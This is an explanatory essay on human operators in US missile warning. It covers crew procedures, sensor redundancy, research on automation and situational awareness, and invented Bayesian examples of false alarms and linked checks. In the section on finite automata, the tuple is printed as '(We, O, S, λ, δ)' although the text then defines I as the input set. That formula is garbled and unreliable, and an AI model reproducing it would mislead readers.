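# Human Operators in Automated Missile Warning: Situational Awareness, Authority and the Evidence on Automation

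## How missile warning works and what its operators do

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, assessing it and reporting it to the people who must take cover, intercept the missile or decide on a response. The United States does this with infrared satellites, large ground radars, computers that turn sensor data into reports, and military crews who check the reports and pass them on. One of those crews works at the Missile Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, where the watch has run without a break since 1966. Shafran (2026), in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, reports more than 7,700 missile events over the roughly two years to May 2026, or about ten a day, and none was a nuclear attack.

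Over several decades, computers have taken on more of the work of missile warning. One argument against this trend is that each further step of automation leaves the operators (the people on duty who monitor, check, report or act on the system's output) with a poorer grasp of events and less real say over them, and that people and machines together cope with surprises better than machines alone. Judging this argument requires knowing who does what in the warning chain, and how fast. This section follows the American chain because much of what outsiders know comes from American documents, though several are old or partly redacted.

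### One launch, step by step

A ballistic missile burns its motor for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts. The satellites detect the burn. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimates that they pick up a Russian missile about one minute after launch, during a burn of four to seven minutes. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer, and his timings are an expert's unofficial reconstruction.

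The satellite detects heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described how the system compared each new infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, and how other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could produce a similar one. A detector that is not sensitive enough misses launches, but one that is too sensitive overwhelms the crews with irrelevant reports. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences over events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America.

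The sensors have improved since then, but the trade-off remains. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET means nuclear detonation), Hayes (2026) quotes a 2011 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. According to that instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but can never reach zero. Somebody therefore has to decide how sensitive the system should be, and this first human judgement in the chain comes long before any launch.

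Next the computers build a track, a numbered record of one missile's position and course that later data can correct. Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* explains that the temperature of a rocket motor's exhaust gases depends on its fuel and design, and the pattern helps to identify the type of missile. One satellite can give only the direction to the missile, so locating it in three dimensions takes two satellites viewing it from different angles. Hayes notes that the 2011 instruction rated coverage of a region as fully sound only where both views existed. The computers gather and interpret the data before they alert an operator.

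Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes a missile warning crew's routine from interviews with members of the U.S. Space Force, which operates the satellites. The service made the interviewees available, so the account is good on procedure but unlikely to dwell on mistakes. A crew has about half a dozen members. Two junior members process the data and call out what they see, two crew chiefs say whether they agree, and another person moves between the chiefs to make sure everyone has the same picture. An operator hears three dings, then checks the trajectory and the flight profile as it builds up on the screen. A second experienced operator alongside confirms aloud that the track is there and where it is heading. Then the crew notifies an operations centre. The alert goes out within minutes of the launch, sometimes within seconds.

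This two-person verification guards against one operator's mistake, such as a misread number, a wrong region or a hasty judgment. It is less effective against faults in the satellites or software, because both operators are looking at the same data.

A separate safeguard with a confusingly similar name applies when an operator sends a report. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a redacted directive on regional warning, required "two action release", in which a single operator pressed the release button twice. This protected against an accidental press but little else, and a site commander could drop the requirement in a crisis. The directive called a report of a launch that never happened a "false report", which the operator had to cancel, and called failure to send a valid report a "mission failure". The harsher label for failing to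 send gave operators a reason to press the button when in doubt.

A voice report in a fixed form accompanies the data message, giving the country of launch, direction, areas at risk and earliest time of impact. Under the 2004 directive, the Missile Warning Center then polled the other ground stations, which could concur, report only the lines where they differed, or answer that they had nothing. The center could discount information it judged invalid before summing up for commanders in the region. In the magazine's more recent account, the crews call the Combined Space Operations Center in California. Staff there work out which bases lie in the risk area, then whether other personnel or ships need a direct call, and then the overall state of the data going out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, an officer at the center recalls that when Iran fired some 200 missiles at Israel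 in October 2024, there was no time for the usual script, so his staff used a shortened one.

When a launch might reach North America, the squadrons that run the satellites and radars report it to the command centre of NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command, as well as to the Missile Warning Center. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), those centres pass processed warnings and threat assessments to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Canadian Prime Minister, among others. NORAD has to determine whether the missile is an attack, and what happens next depends on the answer. A NORAD deputy commander pointed out in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca, that it could be a research launch.

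In 1980 that question could pass through three conferences. Duty officers discussed doubtful data in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened one. Blair gives an idea of the present pace:

| Minutes after launch | Step | Machine or people |
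|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and transmit the data to several command posts | Machine |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat to North America | People |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call advisers | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the possible responses | People |
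| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, computers update the predicted targets, and the teams confirm the attack | Both |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates | People |
| 17 | The President gives an order | People |

The first warheads would explode at 27 to 30 minutes. On these figures, the warning teams have about three minutes from receiving the first data to give their first assessment. The President may well hear of an attack before any radar detects it, and radar detection leaves two to seven minutes for the decision. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner than this timeline allows.

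### Why satellites and radars both have to look

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning motor. A radar tracks a solid object by the radio waves it reflects, whether or not its motor is running. The military calls the use of both "dual phenomenology", which Hart and Goldwater described as a critical feature of the system's design. The two sensors fail for different reasons. Solar glare may cause a false detection by one infrared satellite, or even two, but it gives a radar no object to track. A radar can mistake a falling rocket body for an attack, as one did in October 1979. A satellite and a radar would report the same nonexistent missile on the same path only if two unrelated errors coincided. This is why Space Operations Command states that satellite output cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning by itself.

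This arrangement has two weak spots. One is timing, since the radars confirm an intercontinental attack only after the alarm has travelled most of the way up the chain of command. The other is the routing of data. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four major command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and forwarded the results. A fault in NORAD's equipment could therefore send false information to the other posts while every sensor was working perfectly. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail at once. The direct feeds were valuable because they bypassed NORAD's equipment.

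### What a mistake costs

The same satellite data serve several purposes, and the consequences of a mistake differ for each. In nuclear warning, a false alarm, meaning a warning when there is no attack, could contribute to starting a nuclear war. An attack that the system missed could destroy bombers on the ground and command posts before anyone had reacted. Neither error is tolerable, which explains why official documents repeatedly call for "unambiguous" information. Hayes considers this unrealistic because real information is normally degraded.

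When warning forces in a region, it can be reasonable to accept an error rate that would be too high for nuclear warning. According to U.S. Strategic Command's *Fact Sheets*, forces that receive a warning might evacuate buildings in the threatened area or try to intercept the missile. A false alarm means soldiers spend some time in a shelter unnecessarily, but if they get no warning of a real attack, they may die in their barracks. Because regional missiles have short flight times, commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result.

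Public alerts go to people who have no training and no way to check them. According to Wikipedia's *North American Aerospace Defense Command*, a missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, which has a pre-programmed alert for mobile phones. Every minute officials spend verifying a warning leaves residents one minute less to find shelter. But a false alert frightens a whole population and may teach people to ignore the next one.

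For interception, sensors have to support tracking, fire control, discrimination (telling the real target from other objects) and kill assessment as well as early warning, according to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, a study from a Washington think tank. A warning crew can cancel a mistaken warning, but a crew that has fired at the wrong aircraft cannot take back the shot. Warning and interception can also belong to different governments. The NORAD deputy commander testified that Canadians take part in warning and assessment, but that the decision to engage that follows is entirely American. Evidence from air-defence crews is relevant to nuclear warning, but these differences mean it has to be applied with some care.

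### Awareness, automation and authority

Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an advocacy piece by Americans for Responsible Innovation, restates this standard definition and stresses that each level builds on the one before, so an operator who has not finished perceiving cannot properly understand or project. Problems can arise at any level, even when perception is sound. In March 1980 the system correctly detected four Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, but the computed range of possible impact points for one of them looked unusual, and a threat assessment conference followed.

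The level of automation is how much of a task the machine performs, and it can differ widely across four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. In missile warning, machines do nearly all the gathering and produce the first interpretation, which people check. An operator applies written criteria to decide whether to release a report, then presses a button once or twice to release it, and the network distributes the message. Commanders and the President decide how to respond to an attack. A proposal to "automate missile warning" is therefore vague unless it specifies the stage.

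Another set of terms describes where a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed to a given step until a person approves it. Regional warning messages worked this way under the 2004 directive, since an operator had to release each one. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Aegis, a naval combat system that pairs targets with weapons automatically but lets supervisors override it. With a human out of the loop, the system completes the step and no one can intervene, as when a protection system on an armoured vehicle destroys an incoming rocket within milliseconds. The labels apply to individual steps, so the same warning chain may wait for an operator before releasing a message but pass raw sensor data along automatically.

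An operator can also be in the loop and have very little influence. Formal authority is the right to reject or change what the machine reports, while practical authority is having the time, information, training and backing to use that right. NORAD's crew, for example, was formally responsible for telling the other command posts whether a threat was real. Its equipment sent those posts a continuous stream of messages. The crew could contradict these by telephone, but Hart and Goldwater found that nothing in the NORAD command post showed what the messages contained. The crew got a display of them only after false warnings in June 1980.

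### The claim under test

Hart and Goldwater conceded that the country depended on computers for missile warning but added that "we are not controlled by them", because trained people evaluated the data at every step. The argument against further automation amounts to a prediction that this will stop being true. Its three propositions need separate evidence because any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, operators might understand less but keep their full power to say no, or understand perfectly well but have no time to act.

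1. Automation reduces understanding. As machines take over more of the gathering and interpreting, operators perceive less for themselves, understand less of what they are shown, and become worse at projecting what comes next. The proposition fails if operators relieved of routine work use the spare attention to build a better picture.

2. Automation reduces authority. Operators keep the formal right to reject the machine's report but lose the time, information, training or backing that would make the right usable. It fails if faster processing leaves them with more minutes in which to question the result.

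3. Combinations of people and machines are more robust than machines alone. They hold up better in conditions that the designers did not expect, where automation may be brittle, performing well up to some limit and failing abruptly beyond it. A fair test has to include the machine working by itself, and it has to count the occasions on which the machine was right and a person overruled it.

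## Why automation could weaken the people who supervise it

The idea that automation reduces operators' understanding and authority comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what work remains for people in a process plant once engineers have automated everything they can. She noted that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Nobody planned those tasks as a job, so operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little help in doing them.

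The argument is that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, hard cases. Because operators now watch instead of doing the work, they check less, lose skill, cannot follow how the machine reaches its conclusions, or cannot catch up with events in time. When something happens that the designers did not foresee and the machine gets it wrong, the operators still have the authority to overrule it but are no longer able to do so. Each step of this argument depends on an assumption, and some of the assumptions fit missile warning better than others.

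### The work that remains

The argument starts from the premise that designers will always miss some failures. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch writes that any system can fail and that removing operators does not remove human error. Designers also make errors, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

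If some cases will always defeat the machine, improving it makes the remaining human work more important, because people are needed only for those cases. This is reasonable to assume for missile warning, since U.S. Strategic Command accepted in its 2011 instruction that anomalous reports can never reach zero. Even so, a person may not handle those cases any better than the machine did.

### From doing to watching

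Mica Endsley, whose three-part definition of situational awareness is the standard one, writes that operators who stop doing the work themselves are slow to take over when the automation fails. She calls this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attributes it partly to lost skill and partly to operators losing track of events. They lose track, she writes, because their attention drifts during monitoring, the machine changes the feedback they receive, and they passively receive information they used to work out for themselves.

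In 1995, Endsley and a colleague tested whether automation could weaken the people who supervise it, using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped with decisions. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low awareness, and the researchers thought passive processing was the most likely cause. The amount of control the operator kept made a large difference.

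The phrase "out of the loop" can mislead, because Endsley uses it to describe an operator's understanding of the situation rather than their formal role. An operator who must approve every report may still have only a faint idea of what is going on.

Endsley says in a slide presentation that operators have to keep track of both the process and the automation that runs it. They have to notice failures and also understand the state of the whole system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, found that air defence crews who once worked a weapon against one target at a time now supervise a largely automatic process. Hawley and colleagues warned that nobody understood well what this job involved or how to train people for it.

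Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

This argument depends on people learning more from doing a task than from watching it. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic version. That finding may not apply to missile warning crews, whose manual work would be interpreting raw sensor data rather than steering. Endsley's navigation experiment is a closer match because the machine took over part of the thinking.

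### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on people, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Bainbridge made the same complaint, and Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

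*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

The argument about missile warning concentrates on misuse (relying on automation too much), but disuse (ignoring it) deserves as much attention. According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. Few events are as rare as a nuclear attack, so a crew that has seen many false warnings might dismiss a correct one.

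### Four ways to lose practical authority

When an operator repeatedly checks a reliable machine and finds nothing wrong, other work with more visible results competes for attention. The checks become rarer or more superficial, until an error occurs when nobody is checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that this complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator with nothing else to do may therefore not become complacent in this way.

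Automation bias is a related failure in which the operator follows wrong advice from the machine, or misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. It concerns how much weight the operator gives the machine's answer, whereas complacency concerns how often the operator checks. In both cases, the operator keeps the formal right to reject a report but sees no reason to use it.

Rules that force people to look may not help much. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A second crew member who confirms a track aloud could also do so without taking in what it shows.

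**Loss of skill.** Bainbridge distinguished manual skill from the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Both fade without use. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they retrieve it often, and they develop diagnostic knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again, yet must step in when something has already gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

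Operators who doubt their own judgement have little basis for contradicting a computer, even if the rules permit it. But Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators still had the skill and confidence to overrule the machine. They switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The Missile Warning Center handles about ten missile events a day, so its crews should stay good at recognising ordinary launches. But none of those events was a nuclear attack, which crews can practise for only in exercises. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. She also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the most spending on training.

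Organisations usually install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster. For the same reason, no operator can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, only whether its answer looks acceptable. The operator may still disagree with the computer, but if managers brought it in because human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

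In the extreme case, operators do not know that the automation exists. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is beyond control.

These effects are not inevitable. Barshi (2024) argues in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* that people who know how to work the machine can easily stay in the loop if its design lets them. Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Missile warning has another remedy once the radars can detect the missile. If a radar confirms or contradicts the satellite software's result, the operator does not need to understand the software.

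Operators keep a running mental picture of the process they control. Bainbridge pointed out that this picture consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw data, and that it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has too little time to rebuild that picture and must act on minimal information.

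On Blair's timeline, a warning team has about three minutes to give its first assessment of a possible attack. That is not long to work out both what the sensors detected and whether the software has misread it. The comparison with a process plant is rough, since a crew on watch already has some knowledge of the situation and a missile track has fewer variables than a refinery.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, shows how much can depend on the time an operator has to decide. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. The operator can refuse in both cases, but at step six the computer also acts if the operator is still deciding when the time runs out. If an operator needs four minutes to understand the situation but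 has only one minute to veto, the veto is of little use because the operator must decide before understanding what is happening.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, so she did not conclude that a person should always make the final decision. If engineers could not provide such a response and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

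### An object outside the categories

Weak supervision does little harm as long as the machine is right. The last part of the argument is that it will sometimes be wrong, because automation can be brittle outside the conditions its designers expected. Hollnagel and Dekker give a formal description of a machine that helps to explain why. A finite automaton consists of five things:

A = (We, O, S, λ, δ)

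I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of outputs and S the set of internal states. Given the current state and an input, the rule λ determines the next state and δ determines the next output. Both rules cover only inputs in I, so any other input must be forced into one of the predefined categories for the machine to work properly.

Suppose a simple warning program classifies heat sources by four rules. A source that stays in one place is a fire. A brief flash is reflected sunlight. A source that climbs from land and burns for several minutes is an intercontinental missile, and one that climbs from the sea and burns for a shorter time is a submarine-launched missile. The program works perfectly for years. Then scientists launch a research rocket from a ship, something nobody has done before. The satellites measure everything correctly and the program applies its rules correctly, but it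 outputs "submarine-launched missile" because "research rocket" is not one of the program's four possible outputs.

A confidence score would not necessarily help, since it might measure only how closely the object matches the nearest category, and the research rocket could match very closely. The designers should add an "unknown" category, but it would catch only objects that look unusual to the sensors, so it would miss the research rocket, which looks ordinary to them.

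The imaginary program's wrong answer also has the same format as its correct ones, so the failure isn't obvious, even though it isn't gradual. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and was wary of machines whose performance declines gradually, as people's does, because that kind of failure is harder to notice.

A person might catch the error by using information the program never received. The operator may remember a notice announcing the launch, know that the ship belongs to a research institute, or reason that a single missile would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war, especially when nothing in the news suggests a crisis. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that such flexibility keeps most complex systems running, because designers work from an imagined version of the job and people make up for the ways the real job always differs. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose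 new monitors did not show what the teams needed during heart operations. Before each operation, technicians had to arrange cables, labels and screens in an elaborate procedure to get a usable display, which the teams came to call the "normal" screen.

An operator can help in the same way only if the notice has reached the crew, there is time to think of it, and the operator can see more than the program's label. Someone who sees only the words "submarine-launched missile" has nothing to compare with the notice. Context will also sometimes mislead the operator. A government planning a surprise attack would prefer a quiet week, and might announce a research launch as cover. An operator who dismisses warnings because tensions are low will usually be right, but will also dismiss a real surprise attack made in a calm period.

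Engineers can also give the program the missing context, such as launch notices. This would cover the case of the research rocket, but not cases the engineers fail to foresee. Whether people are worth keeping for those depends on how often they occur and how often people judge them correctly.

### What can be said in reply

The most direct objection is that automation frees attention that people can use to understand the situation. Bainbridge reported evidence on both sides. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. The pilots planned more when the emergency was in the aircraft, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had left the pilots free to think. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better for a single simple task, but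 that an autopilot gave better results in a complex simulated cockpit.

These results suggest that automation helps most when people have too much to do, as when a crew is tracking 200 missiles at once. Despite their warnings about automation, Hawley and colleagues thought modern air defence was too fast and complex to run without it. The case for automation is weaker on a quiet watch with one doubtful detection, when the crew has attention to spare and the machine mainly provides an answer.

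Another objection is that experts could not stay alert even before automation. Bainbridge accepted the findings of vigilance research, the study of how people watch for rare signals, and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore necessary. This is a strong reason not to go back to manual watching, but it does not show that people supervise automation well. It gives some reason to expect that they supervise it badly, because checking a reliable alarm system for faults also requires watching for a rare signal over a long period.

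A more precise objection is that "automation" covers too many different things. In research hosted by NASA, the presenters separate the stages at which a machine can help from the level of help it gives at each one. They accept that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and they connect those problems to lost awareness. But they think transparency, a design that lets people see what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems without giving up the benefits. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) similarly explores intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved.

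If this is right, a computer that combines two satellite views into one track could improve an operator's awareness, while a computer that labels the track an attack could replace the operator's judgement. The claim that automation weakens operators would then be too broad, but it might still hold for automated interpretation and choice.

The most radical objection is that complacency and lost awareness explain nothing. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) repeats John Flach's warning about circular reasoning, in which investigators say that a crew lost awareness because it was complacent, then cite the lost awareness as evidence of complacency. For Dekker, "loss of situation awareness" means only that we now know more than other people apparently knew then. He also endorses Moray and Inagaki's argument that complacency is not a sound concept.

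Part of the dispute is about what counts as too little checking. Attention is limited, and an operator who checks a nearly perfect machine every minute neglects something else. Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, model vigilance in a simple detection task as a choice about how much attention to give, and look for the best policy. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, similarly model economic decisions by people who can process only limited information. These people are unprepared for an event if it is improbable, if the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and if each person gains more from an action when others take it too. A nuclear attack meets the first condition and probably the second.

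So an operator who seldom checks may be behaving sensibly, and it would be unfair to call this complacency after an accident. But infrequent checking still lets errors through. Whether the operator was lazy or rational matters for assigning blame, but much less for deciding whether human review is a real safeguard. How often an operator should check depends on how rare errors are and how much harm an unnoticed one would do. It also depends on whose harm is counted, because in nuclear warning almost all of it would fall on people outside the control room.

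*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, defends the concept of situational awareness by arguing that systems lose it rather than people. This fits the NORAD crew of 1980. They had no display of the messages that their own equipment was sending, so it would be odd to say that they had lost awareness of them.

Dekker's criticism is strongest against accident reports, where investigators already know the outcome. It has less force against an experiment in which researchers measure awareness before the machine fails and decide in advance how much checking is enough. Definitions that do not depend on the outcome make it possible to test the two sides against each other:

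| What to measure | Result that supports the argument | Result that supports the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' understanding just before the machine errs | Worse than among people who interpret the data themselves | As good or better |
| How often they check | Less than the machine's error rate and the stakes justify | About as often as they justify |
| The effect of automating different stages | Awareness falls even when the machine only gathers and combines data | Awareness falls only when the machine also interprets or chooses, or does not fall at all |
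| Time left to question a result | Shorter, because the next step follows sooner | Longer, because processing takes less of it |
| Errors that get through in cases the designers did not foresee | More when people only supervise the machine than when they interpret the data themselves | As many or fewer |

None of these results would show whether people are worth keeping in the chain, because weakened operators might still catch some errors that the machine alone would let through. Answering that question requires comparing people and machine together with the machine alone, and counting the correct warnings that people reject as well as the errors they catch.

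## The arithmetic of rare attacks, false alarms and second checks

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, distinguishes four possible outcomes when a person or machine judges whether a threat is real. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a wartime radar operator on the south coast of Britain who must decide whether dots on a screen are enemy aircraft or noise. Reporting real aircraft is a hit, ignoring them is a miss, reporting noise is a false alarm, and ignoring noise is a correct rejection.

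The operator's results depend on how different aircraft look from noise on the screen and on his threshold, which is how much evidence he wants before raising the alarm. If he lowers it, he gets more hits but also more false alarms. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a U.S. Navy lieutenant's thesis, described the same trade-off in nuclear retaliation, where lowering the chance of failing to answer a real attack raises the chance of answering an imaginary one. This holds for a given set of sensors, but better sensors can reduce both errors. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) proposed a way to calculate both probabilities under four policies, ranging from launching only after impact to launching on warning.

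Developers are most interested in error rates of this kind, but operators care more about how many alarms turn out to be real, as *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) points out. In the paper's made-up example, a cargo scanner detects 90 of 100 bombs and gives a false alarm on only 5% of 10,000 harmless items. That 5% amounts to 500 false alarms, so only 90 of the 590 alarms, or about 15%, are real. The operator therefore learns that alarms are usually wrong, even though the scanner is a good one.

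Nuclear warning is a more extreme case. According to Marsh's figures from NORAD, duty officers held 999 conferences about possible threats from 1977 to 1983. In that period there were six threat assessment conferences and no attacks.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example and its variations are invented. Suppose the probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. One morning it raises an alarm.

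Bayes' rule gives the probability that the alarm is real. It starts from the probability of an attack before the alarm, known as the prior or base rate, and adjusts it for the new evidence:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". Both attacks and quiet days produce alarms, so P(alarm) is the sum of the two:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

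About 1% of the sensor's alarms would signal a real attack. Ten million days would contain 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms, because nearly all of those days are quiet and the sensor can go wrong on any of them.

If a second sensor with the same error rates must also raise the alarm, and the two sensors' errors are independent, only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms remain. That leaves about 10 false alarms alongside 98 detected attacks, so the probability that an alarm signals a real attack rises to about 91%. But the system misses one more attack in every hundred, because both sensors have to detect it.

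If the second sensor instead repeats the first one's false alarm 10% of the time, 1,000 false alarms remain and the probability is only about 9%. Even a repeat rate of 1% would lower it to about 50%. Engineers who tested the second sensor alone would not find the problem, since it could still give a false alarm on just 1 quiet day in 1,000.

The 91% also depends on the prior probability of attack, which nobody can measure because there has never been a nuclear missile attack from which to calculate a rate. If the prior were one in a million, two independent alarms would mean only about a 50% chance of attack.

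### Adding a person

The next step in the example adds a person who reviews every alarm the machines pass on, rejecting 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejecting 5% of real ones. If this person follows the machine and accepts the alarm in 80% of cases, judging only the other 20%, they reject only 18% of false alarms (a fifth of 90%) and 1% of real ones (a fifth of 5%). The 80% is invented, like the other figures, but experimenters have measured how often people follow machines.

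The table gives the results for ten million days with 100 attacks. "Linked" sensors are those with the 10% repeat rate.

| Checks (invented numbers, rounded) | Attacks reported | False alarms passed on | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor and a person who judges every case | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor and a person who copies 80% of the time | 98 | 8,200 | 1% |
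| Two linked sensors | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two linked sensors and a person who judges every case | 93 | 100 | 48% |
| Two linked sensors and a person who copies 80% of the time | 97 | 820 | 11% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two independent sensors and a person who judges every case | 93 | 1 | 99% |
| Two independent sensors and a person who copies 80% of the time | 97 | 8 | 92% |

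The value of having a person judge every case depends on whether the sensors are linked or independent. With linked sensors, the person removes 900 false alarms and misses about 5 real attacks, or roughly 180 false alarms removed for each attack missed. With independent sensors there are only 10 false alarms, and the person removes 9 of them but still misses about 5 attacks. That is worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm is more than about half as bad as missing an attack, which may well be true if the false alarm could start a nuclear war but is plainly untrue for soldiers deciding whether to go to a shelter.

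A person who copies 80% of the time still removes about 180 false alarms for each attack lost, but both totals are only a fifth as large. An organisation that counted only wrongly rejected attacks would think copying was an improvement, because the loss falls from 5 attacks to 1. But copying also removes most of the protection against false alarms, even though a person still reviews every alarm.

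The person in this example reviews only alarms, so they cannot catch an attack that the sensors missed. Cazares's scanner has the same limitation. When she adds a second machine to check whatever the first one flags, the share of alarms that are real rises from 15% to 81%. But the second machine never examines the ten bombs that the first one missed, and it misses two more, so overall detection falls from 90% to 88%. A person who could also raise an alarm without the machine might catch some of the missed attacks, but would also add false alarms.

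### What makes a check independent

Two sensors have independent false alarms if a false alarm from one does not change the probability of a false alarm from the other:

P(second alarm | first alarm, no attack) = P(second alarm | no attack)

Both sides equal 0.001 for the independent sensors in the example, but the left side is 0.1 for the linked sensors. The words "no attack" are essential because any two working sensors will agree during a real attack.

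The usual reason for a link is a common-cause failure. This requires both a shared cause and what Rausand's *Risk Assessment* calls a coupling factor, which exposes all the items to that cause. Two sensors that use the same software are coupled in this way. Engineers often describe the strength of the link with a beta factor, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The 10% repeat rate in the example has much the same role.

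Marsh estimated how often two false alarms would overlap by chance for long enough to launch a counter-strike. She took six threat assessment conferences in six years as a rate of one false alarm a year, and calculated that, for intercontinental missiles, the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Dividing 27 by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives a probability of about 0.00005, so she put the expected wait at 19,467 years or longer. This estimate assumes that the alarms are independent, and even a small link between them could invalidate it. If one sensor's warning were enough for a launch, the wait might be as short as a year.

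Marsh assumed that the false alarms were independent. If one in ten spread to the other kind of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about every 10 years instead of every 19,467. Her count of false alarms is also rough, because one of the conferences concerned real missiles that the Soviet Union launched from the Kuril Islands in 1980.

A person who looks at the same data as the machine is like a linked sensor. If a fault puts a convincing attack into the data, as happened at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, the software reports an attack and the operator sees one on the screen. The 90% rejection rate in the example is an average. The operator might reject nearly all the false alarms that look odd and almost none of those that look real, and the ones that get through two linked sensors will tend to look real. The 48% in the table is therefore optimistic, and the true figure could be much closer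 to 9%.

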